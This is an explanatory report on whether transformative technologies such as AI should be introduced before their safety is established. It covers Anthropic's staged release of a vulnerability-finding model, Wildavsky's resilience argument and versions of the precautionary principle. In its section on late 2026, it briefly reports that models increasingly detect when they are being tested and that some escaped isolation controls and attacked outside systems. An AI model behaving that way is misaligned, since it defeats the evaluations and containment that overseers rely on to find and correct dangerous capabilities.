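# Proceed and adapt, or wait for safety: the argument over when to introduce transformative technology

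## What the dispute is about

When a powerful new technology appears, people usually have to decide what to do with it before they know how dangerous it is. Proceed-and-adapt is the position that society should introduce the technology before anyone has established its safety, and deal with harms as they appear. Wait-for-safety is the position that society should hold the technology back until someone has shown that it meets a stated safety standard. People have had this argument over medicines, industrial chemicals and nuclear power, and are now having it over artificial intelligence (AI).

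A decision from April 2026 illustrates most of the argument. The AI company Anthropic had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system with a reputation for security. Such a model could help defenders find and fix flaws, or help attackers find and exploit them. Nobody could rule out severe damage or quantify it.

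Anthropic could sell access to everyone, give it to a few, or keep the model in-house. Selling to everyone would have helped small software teams, but also criminals. Keeping the model in-house would have left the software flaws unfixed, and Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long. The company gave the model to eleven large organisations and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. By early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 more organisations. A week later it released Fable 5, a version for the general public. Fable 5 passes riskier requests to a weaker model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

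Someone who favours proceed-and-adapt can ask what all the other defenders lost in those two months, while a supporter of wait-for-safety can ask why the company selling the model got to judge that its safeguards were good enough.

### The two positions and the scale between them

Supporters of proceeding and adapting argue that nobody can foresee all of a technology's faults before people use it, so a society that waits gives up both the benefits and much of the knowledge that would make the technology safer. They also argue that most harms are small enough to put right afterwards, through courts, recalls, insurance and better engineering.

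The case for waiting for safety starts from harms that cannot be repaired because they arrive too fast, spread too far or last too long. These harms often fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Supporters of waiting therefore argue that those who build and profit from a technology should first show that it is safe enough, and that people would still benefit from it if it came ten years later.

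Few people hold either view about everything. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, the American policy analyst Adam Thierer (2022) argues for permissionless innovation, the policy default that anyone may try new technology without prior approval unless someone shows serious harm. But he accepts strict precaution where the harm is, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and he counts autonomous weapons among those cases. People who ask for proof of safety usually want developers to show safety up to some threshold rather than with certainty, according to *Precautionary Principles*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), which more than 71,000 people have signed, calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks only until there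 is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely.

So the two positions are the ends of a scale, with a good deal of room in between.

| Policy | What happens while the evidence is incomplete | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | Anyone may use the technology; courts and regulators act after harm | Most new software |
| Release with monitoring | Anyone may use it; the developer or a regulator watches and can step in | Fable 5 |
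| Staged release | Selected users get it, and the circle widens with experience | Mythos Preview |
| Approval before release | Nobody outside trials may use it until a regulator agrees | New medicines in the United States |
| Conditional ban | Nobody may build it until stated conditions hold | The proposal in the *Statement on Superintelligence* |
| Permanent ban | Nobody may build or use it, and no condition ends the ban | Certain weapons |

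Staged release and approval differ in what happens if good evidence never arrives. A developer can keep widening a staged release, whereas a medicine without approval stays off the market. Much of the dispute in practice is about which of these defaults should apply.

### Developing, deploying and adopting

Arguments about "releasing AI" often treat three decisions as one: whether to develop a system at all, whether to deploy it (make it available for real use outside the company that built it), and how fast to let adoption spread once people can get it. A handful of companies, and the governments that oversee them, decide what to develop. A single company can decide on its own to deploy. Adoption depends on millions of employers, schools, hospitals and households.

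A person can consistently want to stop one of these and want more of another. Anthropic developed Mythos Preview but declined to deploy it generally. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is about development, so a company that obeyed it could not build superintelligence even for internal use. In *Stop!*, Geoff Ralston (2026) asks the leading AI companies not to build AI that rapidly improves itself until they have clear evidence of safety, but he also wants people to use existing models more widely.

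The distinction also matters for safety, because a decision not to deploy a model does not protect against harm during development, for instance if thieves steal the model or it breaks out of a test.

Access to a technology also doesn't guarantee its adoption. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in firms, points out that a firm with access still has to find valuable uses, get its workers to take them up and fit the tool into existing routines. People disagree about how long this takes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a slow view, on which approval rules, liability, organisational habits and infrastructure will delay adoption however capable the systems become. Earlier technologies of this breadth took decades to transform economies. On the fast view, capable enough systems could overcome those obstacles themselves, so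 the pace of earlier technologies would no longer be a guide.

Individuals have adopted generative AI quickly so far. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) counts from the year of each technology's first usable product, which for generative AI is the language model GPT-2 in 2019 by its reckoning. After five to six years, 39 to 45 per cent of adults were using generative AI. Internet access reached that share of households in five years, while personal computers took 22 and electricity 26. Firms have adopted generative AI more slowly than their own workers, as they did with electricity and the PC. Proceeding and adapting works better when adoption is slow, because people can notice a harm while few are exposed to it. Adoption as fast as the internet's leaves much less time for that.

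### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How sensible each position looks depends on how much people know about the danger. *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* recounts that in 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Later writers added ignorance as a third category. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the terms, a decision involves risk when the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and can assign them probabilities, uncertainty when the outcomes are known but the probabilities are missing or vague, and ignorance when some of the possible outcomes are unknown.

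The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has examples of risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Asbestos counts as a risk from 1965, because both the diseases it causes and their likelihood were known by then. Antibiotics in animal feed count as a case of uncertainty from 1969, because scientists knew that resistance might spread to people but not how likely that was. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were a case of ignorance before 1974, because nobody had foreseen that they might damage the ozone layer. A danger can also change category. The agency classes asbestos as a case of ignorance before 1959 with respect to the cancer mesothelioma.

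Suppose, for example, that a new drug would save 1,000 lives among a million patients. If it kills one patient in 10,000, it will kill 100 people, so there is a case for approving it. If we know only that it kills between one in 100 and one in a million, it could kill anywhere from 10,000 people to one, and we can't tell whether it would save more people than it kills. Under ignorance, the calculation may leave out the most important effect, such as harm to the patients' children, and nobody could tell from the calculation that it was missing.

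The philosopher Dominic Roser thinks the line between risk and uncertainty hardly matters in practice. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, he argues that policymakers almost always have some estimate of the probabilities and should use the best one they have, however weak its basis, though he still favours precaution. He has a point, since a regulator whose best overall estimate is one death in 5,000 can weigh 200 lives lost against 1,000 saved. But his argument does little to address ignorance, because an estimate covers only the outcomes that somebody thought to include.

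### Two ways to be wrong

A society can permit a technology that turns out harmful, or block one that turns out safe. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner call a needless restriction a regulatory false positive and a missed danger a false negative. This report avoids the statistical terms "type I error" and "type II error" because writers use them in opposite ways. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "type I error" to mean a false alarm about harm, while *Drug Evaluations*, a paper on American drug testing, uses it to mean the approval of a bad drug.

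Asbestos is the standard example of a technology wrongly permitted. Defenders of permissionless innovation often cite medicines as examples of technologies wrongly blocked. *Counterpoint*, an opinion article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, attributes up to 15,000 deaths to the US drug regulator's slow approval of the ulcer drug misoprostol in the early 1980s. That is an upper figure from committed advocates, but regulators do have a reason to delay drugs. Patients killed by a bad drug can be identified and their deaths may lead to lawsuits, whereas patients who die for want of a good drug may never have heard of it. A regulator who fears blame will therefore lean towards blocking.

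The bias can also work in the opposite direction. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so the jobs and profits were visible long before the victims were.

A stricter safety standard makes wrongful permission rarer and wrongful blocking more common. Better evidence can reduce both, but the parties disagree here too, because some of the evidence comes only from use. Wrongful blocking is also hard to discover. Hansen and Tickner count a case as wrongful blocking only when later science gives at least "high confidence", which starts at 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. That evidence may never emerge if nobody uses the product.

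### What makes a technology transformative

The dispute is sharper for a transformative technology than for most new products, because a transformative technology spreads through many sectors, changes how institutions work, and is hard to withdraw afterwards. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) make the difficulty of withdrawal central in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. They define transformative change as practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available.

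Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's main example is electricity. It is a general purpose technology, meaning that it starts with much room for improvement and comes to be used widely and for many purposes, with effects far beyond its own industry. Getting rid of it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, because hospitals and trade depend on it. Nuclear weapons lack that breadth, but they permanently changed relations between the great powers, so Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat them as transformative within a narrow domain. The agricultural and industrial revolutions, which changed the basic measures of human welfare, are at the top of their scale. Clusters of technologies seem to have caused those revolutions, and AI might cause a change of that size too, since it is more a method for producing many technologies than a single technology.

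A change can be irreversible without being harmful; hardly anyone wants to give up electricity, for example. But if a technology turns out badly, the obvious remedy is to withdraw it, and that gets harder as more of society relies on it. "Adapting" then has to mean living with the technology and repairing the damage it causes.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI is changing quickly in several of these respects. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and that at least 700 million people used leading systems each week. As of December, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and more than a billion people use AI. Meanwhile, testing has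 become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed before release. Some models have also done harm during tests. Ralston notes that several leading companies have reported that models got past the controls meant to isolate them and attacked outside systems.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Waiting here means that the government holds off while the technology goes ahead, which is the opposite of wait-for-safety.

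By the end of November the argument had turned to whether AI development should stop. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reported that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had called for a pause in training the most advanced models. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that enforcing a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of pacing AI, which means slowing its development without stopping it. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, answered the next day for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to allow time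 for an international agreement. As Lifland reads him, Amodei thinks a slowdown within the United States could be enough to make the danger very small, whereas Lifland thinks that would take many years.

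## The argument for trying first

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the fullest case for proceeding and adapting. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. A few days later Wildavsky (1979) defended an early version of this case in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*. He argued that trying to eliminate risk is futile and leaves people worse off. People had always learned by trial and error, he wrote, but critics of nuclear power wanted to forbid people from trying anything without a guarantee against harm. He called this rule "trial without error" and thought it would have ruled out the steam engine.

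Wildavsky turned the argument into a general theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means working out the dangers beforehand and preventing them, usually through central regulation. Resilience means letting many people try things while society builds its capacity to recover when something goes wrong. Short (1990) reports in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* that he wanted people to judge a risk by its "net benefit" instead of requiring "no harm".

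### How taking risks could make people safer

Plenty of people accept risk as the price of wealth or convenience. Wildavsky went further and argued that risk-taking improves health and safety themselves.

One reason to try first is that small errors reveal dangers nobody knew about. First models are rarely reliable, but later generations tend to be safer because designers learn from experience and fix the faults. They can't do that if nobody builds the first model. Wildavsky applied the same idea to societies in his "rule of sacrifice", which holds that the whole stays stable because its parts take risks and some of them fail. For example, if a bakery's new recipe makes customers ill, the bakery may close, but the town still has bread and the other bakers know what to avoid.

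Wealth also pays for protection. In the interview *Aaron Wildavsky*, Wildavsky told Phillips that nobody could have prepared a remedy for AIDS before the disease appeared, but a country with a biotechnology industry could respond to it. Other general resources, such as knowledge and good communications, also help against dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Wildavsky and Wildavsky note in *Risk and Safety* that the American death rate fell from 1,622 per 100,000 people a year at the start of the twentieth century to 840 in 2003. They also cite an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

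The claim that "richer is safer" is more convincing as a statement about averages than as a guide to individual decisions. In his review of *Searching for Safety*, Katzman (1988) noted that people in relatively poor Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada, and attributed this largely to lifestyle. Rich countries are healthier than poor ones, but a regulator can't infer from this whether banning a particular chemical would make anyone ill.

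Finally, blocking a new risk can leave an old one in place. Chlorine in tap water forms small amounts of chloroform, a weak carcinogen, but without chlorine people would catch diseases from the water. Wildavsky therefore wanted to compare nuclear power with the energy sources people would use instead.

He also thought that cautious officials lose track of how cautious they are. Engineers once estimated the load on a bridge and then multiplied it by a safety factor. He complained that regulators instead add a margin at every step of a long calculation. If each of ten steps doubles the margin, the final figure is 1,024 times stricter than the best estimate, without anyone having decided that it should be.

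### The proactionary principle and permissionless innovation

Other writers turned similar ideas into rules for policymakers. The philosopher Max More drafted his after a 2004 summit held by the Extropy Institute, a group that promoted radical improvement of human life through technology. In *The Proactionary Principle*, he objects that precautionary rules cover the dangers of a new technology but not the dangers of doing without it. He would place the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction, deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, and judge man-made risks by the same standard as natural ones. In a 2005 revision, he added that officials should arrange to revisit each decision once conditions may have changed.

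More allows restrictions, but only where the probability and severity of the possible harm are both significant. This test could prevent restrictions in some of the worst cases. Suppose a technology has one chance in 1,000 of killing 100 million people. The expected loss is 100,000 lives, but an official who considers 0.1 per cent insignificant would have no grounds to restrict it. More also tells officials to prefer measures with the highest expected value, which would take those lives into account, but he applies this advice to the choice between measures once a restriction is admissible.

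Adam Thierer, inspired by *Searching for Safety*, made the best-known version of the argument. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), he asks officials who want an exception for serious harm to support it with a benefit-cost analysis that counts what people lose by going without the invention. He does not want to abolish regulation. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (Technology Liberation Front, 2017), he wrote that most defenders of the phrase mean roughly that governments should give innovators more breathing room and not rush to regulate. He accepts, for instance, that governments restrict possession of uranium and bazookas.

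Thierer's exception is hard to apply. In the 2016 book, he wrote that precaution might make sense for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but that it generally makes no sense for harms that are improbable, intangible, distant, reversible or trivial. Many of the harms people argue about have features from both lists. An AI catastrophe, for example, would be irreversible, but experts disagree about how likely it is and when it might happen. It doesn't qualify if a harm must meet all the conditions. In his 2022 essay, *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, Thierer joined a similar list with "or", so a catastrophic harm could qualify even if it was improbable. Taken literally, that version would also admit any tangible harm, however small.

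### The argument in five premises

Wildavsky, More and Thierer each supply parts of the following argument:

1. People cannot foresee most of the harms of a new technology.
2. Using the technology reveals those harms.
3. The early errors are small enough for society to survive.
4. People can correct the errors in time.
5. Delay has victims too.

Therefore, society should permit new technology by default.

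Wildavsky's evidence about foresight was informal. He told Phillips that he had asked many people and searched the literature for predictions of important developments in his lifetime, such as nuclear warfare or the computer revolution, and had found essentially none. This claim is too strong, since H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one. Baum (2015) argues in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* that people rarely know nothing about a threat, and that the little they know is usually enough to begin analysing it.

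But a prediction alone is not enough to prevent a harm. According to Wildavsky and Wildavsky, officials need to know what the harm will be, how probable it is and which remedy would work. For every warning that comes true there may be dozens that don't, and a society that acts on all of them will run short of money for the real dangers. So a weaker version of the premise still holds, which is that people often have some idea of what could go wrong but can't tell which warnings are right.

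The objection to learning through use is that there are other ways to learn. Short points out that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists discovered through research and closer monitoring. A harm can also go unnoticed through decades of use, as it did with asbestos. Wildavsky replied, borrowing from the economist Herbert Simon, that research costs money too and is often less reliable than experience. Thierer adds that rules written in advance will miss any harm that nobody imagined.

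That is a good case for some use, but it doesn't show how much use is justified. Wildavsky himself recommended sampling the unknown "in small doses". Drug trials and staged releases both do this, and many supporters of waiting would accept either.

Small doses also help to keep early errors survivable, provided that the errors are independent. Suppose that 100 towns each build a different kind of power plant, and each plant has a 5 per cent chance of serious failure. About five towns will lose power, the other 95 can help them, and everyone learns which designs to avoid. If all 100 towns instead buy the same design, with a 5 per cent chance of a flaw that disables every plant, the average number of failures is still five. But if the flaw is there, every town loses power and none can help the others.

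Wildavsky wrote that backups work only if they do not fail together with the thing they back up, and Short objects that large, tightly connected systems often don't meet that condition. In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky proposed variety as the answer. He wanted many sources of energy, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the industry. He also argued that heavy safety rules can concentrate risk in a few large organisations, because small firms can't afford to comply. His answer makes sense, but it means that society might have to restrict a technology because it had become so successful. AI already resembles the towns with a single design in one respect, because a handful of companies supply the leading models and a flaw in one of them can affect a great many users at once.

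Even a survivable error does lasting damage if nobody corrects it, and the people who could correct it may have little reason to do so. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, give the example of fossil fuel companies, which gain from producing sooner and bear only part of the cost of contamination. Short adds that companies, governments and unions often protect their short-term interests, and that governments sometimes hide what they know. Thierer replies that injured people can sue, regulators can order recalls, and people have been good at adapting to new technologies.

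Those remedies take time, and the time available depends on how fast people adopt the technology. Suppose 10,000 people start using a product, its harm takes two years to show up, and correcting it takes another two. If the number of users doubles each year, 160,000 people will be using the product by the time the harm is corrected. If the number grows tenfold each year, 100 million will be, and a regulator working at the same speed will face a national emergency instead of a product recall.

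Defenders of permissionless innovation often use driverless cars to argue that delaying a technology can lead to deaths. Human drivers killed about 40,000 people on American roads in 2016, according to *Counterpoint*, and driverless cars could reduce road deaths by up to 90 per cent. The article cites a model in which a regulatory delay of 5 per cent could lead to 15,500 more deaths, and a delay of 25 per cent could lead to 112,400 more.

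Such figures depend on how safe the cars turn out to be, which is what the regulator wants to find out. If full adoption cut 40,000 annual deaths by 90 per cent, delaying it by a year would lead to 36,000 more deaths, but if it raised deaths by 10 per cent, the same delay would prevent 4,000. More could rightly answer that cautious people make the opposite mistake when they assume that a restriction harms nobody, since delay does have victims whenever the technology turns out well. But the number of those victims is no easier to know in advance than the number of people the technology would harm.

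### Why survival and correction carry the argument

If early errors might be fatal, or if nobody could correct them in time, the other premises no longer support permitting the technology. People's inability to foresee harms becomes a reason for caution, and using the technology reveals the danger too late for anyone to act on it. Wildavsky mocked the refusal to take risks by comparing it to a gangster's threat that your first mistake will be your last, but the threat is accurate when an error could destroy the society that makes it.

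The argument for trying first depends heavily on whether a society can survive its mistakes. Suppose that a society tries 100 technologies, each of which brings one unit of benefit and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that does ten units of harm. On average the society gains 100 units and loses ten, so it should try them all. If a disaster would instead destroy the society, its chance of surviving all 100 trials is only 37 per cent.

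Wildavsky accepted that prevention is sometimes better. He told Phillips that people should prevent a danger when they know what will happen, how and when, and what to do about it without making things worse. He gave public-health measures as an example. Short reports a similar rule from *Searching for Safety*, that anticipation is preferable when people can predict the change well and know how to respond. When only one of these conditions held, Wildavsky still leaned towards resilience.

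Those conditions are about knowledge, but elsewhere Wildavsky wrote about the severity of harm. In the 1979 letter he argued that society should guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest afterwards. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) write that if the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Wildavsky also agreed in *Searching for Safety* that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

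The two kinds of condition conflict when a danger is both catastrophic and poorly understood. Lack of knowledge is a reason to rely on resilience, because nobody knows what to prevent, but severity is a reason to attempt prevention anyway, because there may be no recovery. Wildavsky seems to have given more weight to knowledge. He told Phillips that even the strongest critics of releasing genetically engineered organisms thought a disaster improbable, and he considered it foolish to give up large benefits within a couple of decades to avoid so remote a danger. Wildavsky and Weiner also saw a problem with deciding by severity, since people can imagine an unlimited number of disasters and a society could exhaust itself preparing for ones that never happen. Baum finds that resilience and conventional risk analysis can both mishandle unlikely catastrophes. Much of the disagreement about advanced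 AI concerns a catastrophic and poorly understood danger, so Wildavsky's work gives some support to each side.

### Inevitability and past progress

Two other arguments for proceeding are common, and both are weaker. One is that the technology will arrive whatever anyone does. Even Short, who disagrees with Wildavsky about a great deal, thought that policy could do little about biotechnology except demand responsible behaviour and cope with the dangers. A permanent ban on an unstoppable technology would be pointless, but the technology can still be dangerous, and it might arrive later or with better safeguards. The claim also conflicts with the concern for victims of delay, because if nobody can delay a technology, delay has no victims. Thierer doesn't rely on inevitability. In a Technology Liberation Front post about AI, he warned policymakers not to assume that important innovations "will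 just magically come about". A more careful version of the argument is that rivals would go ahead if one company or country stopped, but whether they would depends on who they are and how they would respond.

The other argument is that progress has always turned out well. A post on Econlib (2007) about More's principle compares the present with the year 1000 and concludes that we are lucky "proaction prevailed over precaution". Wildavsky argued similarly that because society keeps getting safer even as people introduce new hazards, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. But people did not get safer through trial and error alone. Short credits part of the improvement to public-health monitoring, which might not have happened if governments had been as passive as Wildavsky seemed to want.

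A good record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If ten past technologies had each carried a 5 per cent chance of ruin, people would still have had a 60 per cent chance of surviving all ten, and their record would have looked perfect. The history of a single technology is more useful, because it can show how long people took to notice a particular harm and whether they could still correct it.

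## The precautionary principle and whether it can guide a decision

Wildavsky never settled what to do about a danger that is both catastrophic and poorly understood. In such cases, supporters of waiting usually turn to the precautionary principle, a family of rules about acting against a possible harm before anyone has proved it is real. Critics argue that the mild versions are empty and that nobody could follow the strict ones.

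The precautionary principle takes its name from the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, where *Vorsorge* means roughly "providing for the future". Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, traces the idea to West Germany in the 1970s, where it was part of the response to acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. In 1987, a conference on protecting the North Sea accepted that governments might have to limit the most dangerous substances before scientists had clear proof of damage.

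The German philosopher Hans Jonas developed a similar idea. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed a "heuristic of fear" of giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Critics object that anyone who does this for long will end up with false beliefs. Defenders reply that regulators' job is to prevent harm, so they can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a scientist would need to announce a discovery.

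Jonas also wanted an absolute ban on risking the extermination of humanity, however unlikely it was. This is harder to defend because, as Munthe (2020) points out in *Precautionary Principle*, every option carries some slight risk of whatever outcome the ban covers. Building advanced AI might end in extinction, but so might a pandemic that advanced AI could have stopped. The ban would therefore forbid both building it and not building it, and would not help anyone choose between them.

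### Weak and strong forms

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, governments may not put off cost-effective precautions against serious or irreversible environmental damage merely because the science is still uncertain. It doesn't specify which precautions to take or who has the burden of proof.

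In January 1998, about thirty scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle. They declared that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even if some causes and effects are not fully established, and that the activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof. Kaivanto notes that the Wingspread statement drops several of the Rio Declaration's limits. It doesn't mention costs, it makes no allowance for poorer countries, and the threatened harm need not be serious or irreversible.

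Some activists have gone further. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate committee that the principle requires preventing risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto observes that this wording, read literally, demands 100 per cent proof, which is more than a criminal court needs to convict.

### Harm, knowledge and remedy

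Most versions of the precautionary principle share a structure that Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, divide into a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. If the possible harm is bad enough and the evidence for it is good enough, people should apply the remedy. For an AI model, the harm might be that criminals use it to shut down hospitals, the knowledge might be that testers have used it to break into a copy of a hospital network, and the remedy might be to give it only to people who defend networks. Changing any of the three parts produces a different principle, which is one reason people who argue about "the" precautionary principle often misunderstand each other.

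The knowledge condition is hard to specify because people can be uncertain about the probability of a harm as well as about the harm itself. Carter and Peterson imagine two activities that threaten a species of salmon. We know that one has a 30 per cent chance of wiping out the species, and we have weak evidence that the other has an 80 per cent chance. It isn't obvious which activity a regulator should restrict first. Disputes about AI often take this form, with one side citing a small but well-measured danger and the other a large but poorly measured one.

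It seems natural to accept weaker evidence when the harm would be worse, but Carter and Peterson point out that the parties will disagree about how bad the harm is. An environmental regulator may regard the loss of the salmon as a disaster, while a construction company may not. If anyone's alarm is enough to lower the standard of evidence, the standard will be low for almost everything. Carter and Peterson argue that such a principle needs a further rule about whose interests count, and that the obvious candidates have serious problems.

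### Three attempts at a usable rule

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from maximin, a rule that tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is far too cautious. Someone offered a choice between a lottery that pays 6 or 7 and one that pays 5 or 15 would have to take the first, even if 15 were almost certain. So Gardiner borrows conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, maximin applies only if:

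1. people cannot know the probabilities, or their estimates are extremely insecure;
2. they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner gives buying insurance as an everyday example. He also thinks most disagreement about precaution against climate change is over whether these conditions hold, for instance which outcomes are unacceptable.

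Martin Peterson, co-author of the salmon example, formulated a rule for narrowing a list of options. People first decide how bad an outcome would have to be to count as intolerable, then eliminate every option with a non-zero probability of an outcome that bad. They need another rule to choose among the remaining options, and if every option carries even a tiny chance of such an outcome, none will remain.

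Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* tries to make the principle's parts work together. Steel starts from a position close to Rio's, that people should avoid decision rules that let scientific uncertainty paralyse them in the face of serious environmental threats. People can then adjust the harm condition, knowledge condition and remedy to the case, as long as they meet the requirements of consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the consistent precautions. In practice, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people would choose a safety target and then require as little evidence of danger as they can without making the principle contradict itself.

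### A worked example

Suppose a company can release a new AI model to everyone, release it in stages or hold it back. The model is either safe or dangerous, and the company puts the chance of danger at 5 per cent. The numbers below are invented and stand for units of benefit or harm to society. An option's regret is how much less it yields than the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances.

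| Option | If safe | If dangerous | Expected value at 5% danger | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −400 | 75 | −400 | 400 |
| Staged release | 60 | −60 | 54 | −60 | 60 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Each rule leads to a different decision. Release has the highest expected value, which is the average outcome weighted by probability. Maximin selects the option with the best worst case, which is holding, because its outcome can't fall below zero. Minimax regret selects the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best possible result. That option is staged release, which can fall short by at most 60 units, whereas holding a safe model falls short by 100.

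The expected values depend on the 5 per cent chance of danger. Once that chance exceeds about 10.5 per cent, staged release has a higher expected value than full release, and above 50 per cent holding has the highest. Maximin and minimax regret use no probabilities, so they would recommend the same options if the chance of danger were one in a million. Ignoring probabilities is an advantage if the 5 per cent is a guess, but a serious weakness if it is a good estimate.

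The regret calculation also assumes that a staged release contains the damage. If thieves could steal the model during the first stage and cause 120 units of harm, the largest regret from staging would rise to 120 and minimax regret would favour holding. A company that calls its staged release precautionary should therefore be able to show why the harm would stay small.

Gardiner's version gives no guidance here if the company trusts its estimate, or if people would care a great deal about gaining 60 or 100 units. Peterson's rule excludes only full release if people find losses above 100 intolerable, but it also excludes staged release if they find losses above 50 intolerable. Steel's version would lead to staged release if the safety target is to avoid losses above 100, because staged release meets that target and sacrifices less than holding.

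Defenders of precaution have disagreed about which decision rule best expresses the idea. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm and Clarke favour minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Hansson favours maximin because he sees precaution as avoiding the worst outcome. In his example, a chemical might save a dying lake but would harm animals that drink the water. Minimax regret recommends adding the chemical, while maximin recommends against it because in the worst case the lake dies anyway and the animals suffer too. As Steel says, the precautionary principle can't be identical to both rules, because they contradict each other.

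### Does the strong form forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that the principle in its strongest forms is incoherent. Regulations carry risks of their own, so a rule against creating risks will often forbid the regulation as well as the technology. For example, a regulator who had to avoid every possible harm could not have allowed either CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, or their substitutes. Kaivanto recounts that the substitutes did much less harm to the ozone layer, or none, but that some were toxic to laboratory animals and many cost more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. The substitutes also contribute to global warming.

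The same thing can happen in the AI example. Suppose criminals will soon have a similar model anyway, so holding this one back would leave software flaws unfixed and could lead to a loss of 150 units. All three options might then do serious harm, so a strong principle that rules out any such option would rule out all three.

One reply, suggested by the philosopher Per Sandin, is to apply the principle only to the danger at hand. On this view, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery to prevent infection need not consider that bacteria may become resistant. Steel objects that there is no good reason to ignore a plausible and significant harm. Other defenders argue that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. Steel replies that passing a regulation is also an action, so this distinction would count against the regulation as much as in its favour.

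Steel's consistency requirement is a better answer. If the target is to avoid losses above 100, full release and holding both fail, but staged release passes because it risks only 60. The principle therefore permits a precaution without also forbidding it. If no option meets the target, people have to relax it or demand stronger evidence before a danger counts.

The Rio version also avoids the objection that the principle can rule out every option, since it only forbids using scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Gardiner's version avoids it because maximin always leaves at least one option. Blackwelder's version does not avoid it, and the Wingspread version does so only if people take seriously its further requirement to examine all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

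Sunstein concludes that officials should use standard cost-benefit analysis. Munthe replies that this doesn't follow, because objections to some versions of the principle don't rule out all of them. He argues that precaution and the lack of it both have downsides, and that a sound principle has to explain how much precaution is justified. He also counts delay as an option, since people can often learn more before they decide. This seems right, but it means giving up the idea that precaution is automatically the safe choice.

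### Is the weak form trivial?

The weak form of the principle may require too little, even if the strong form requires too much. Critics say the Rio Declaration, which states the weak form, forbids only a mistake that nobody makes, because no reasonable person demands certainty before taking precautions.

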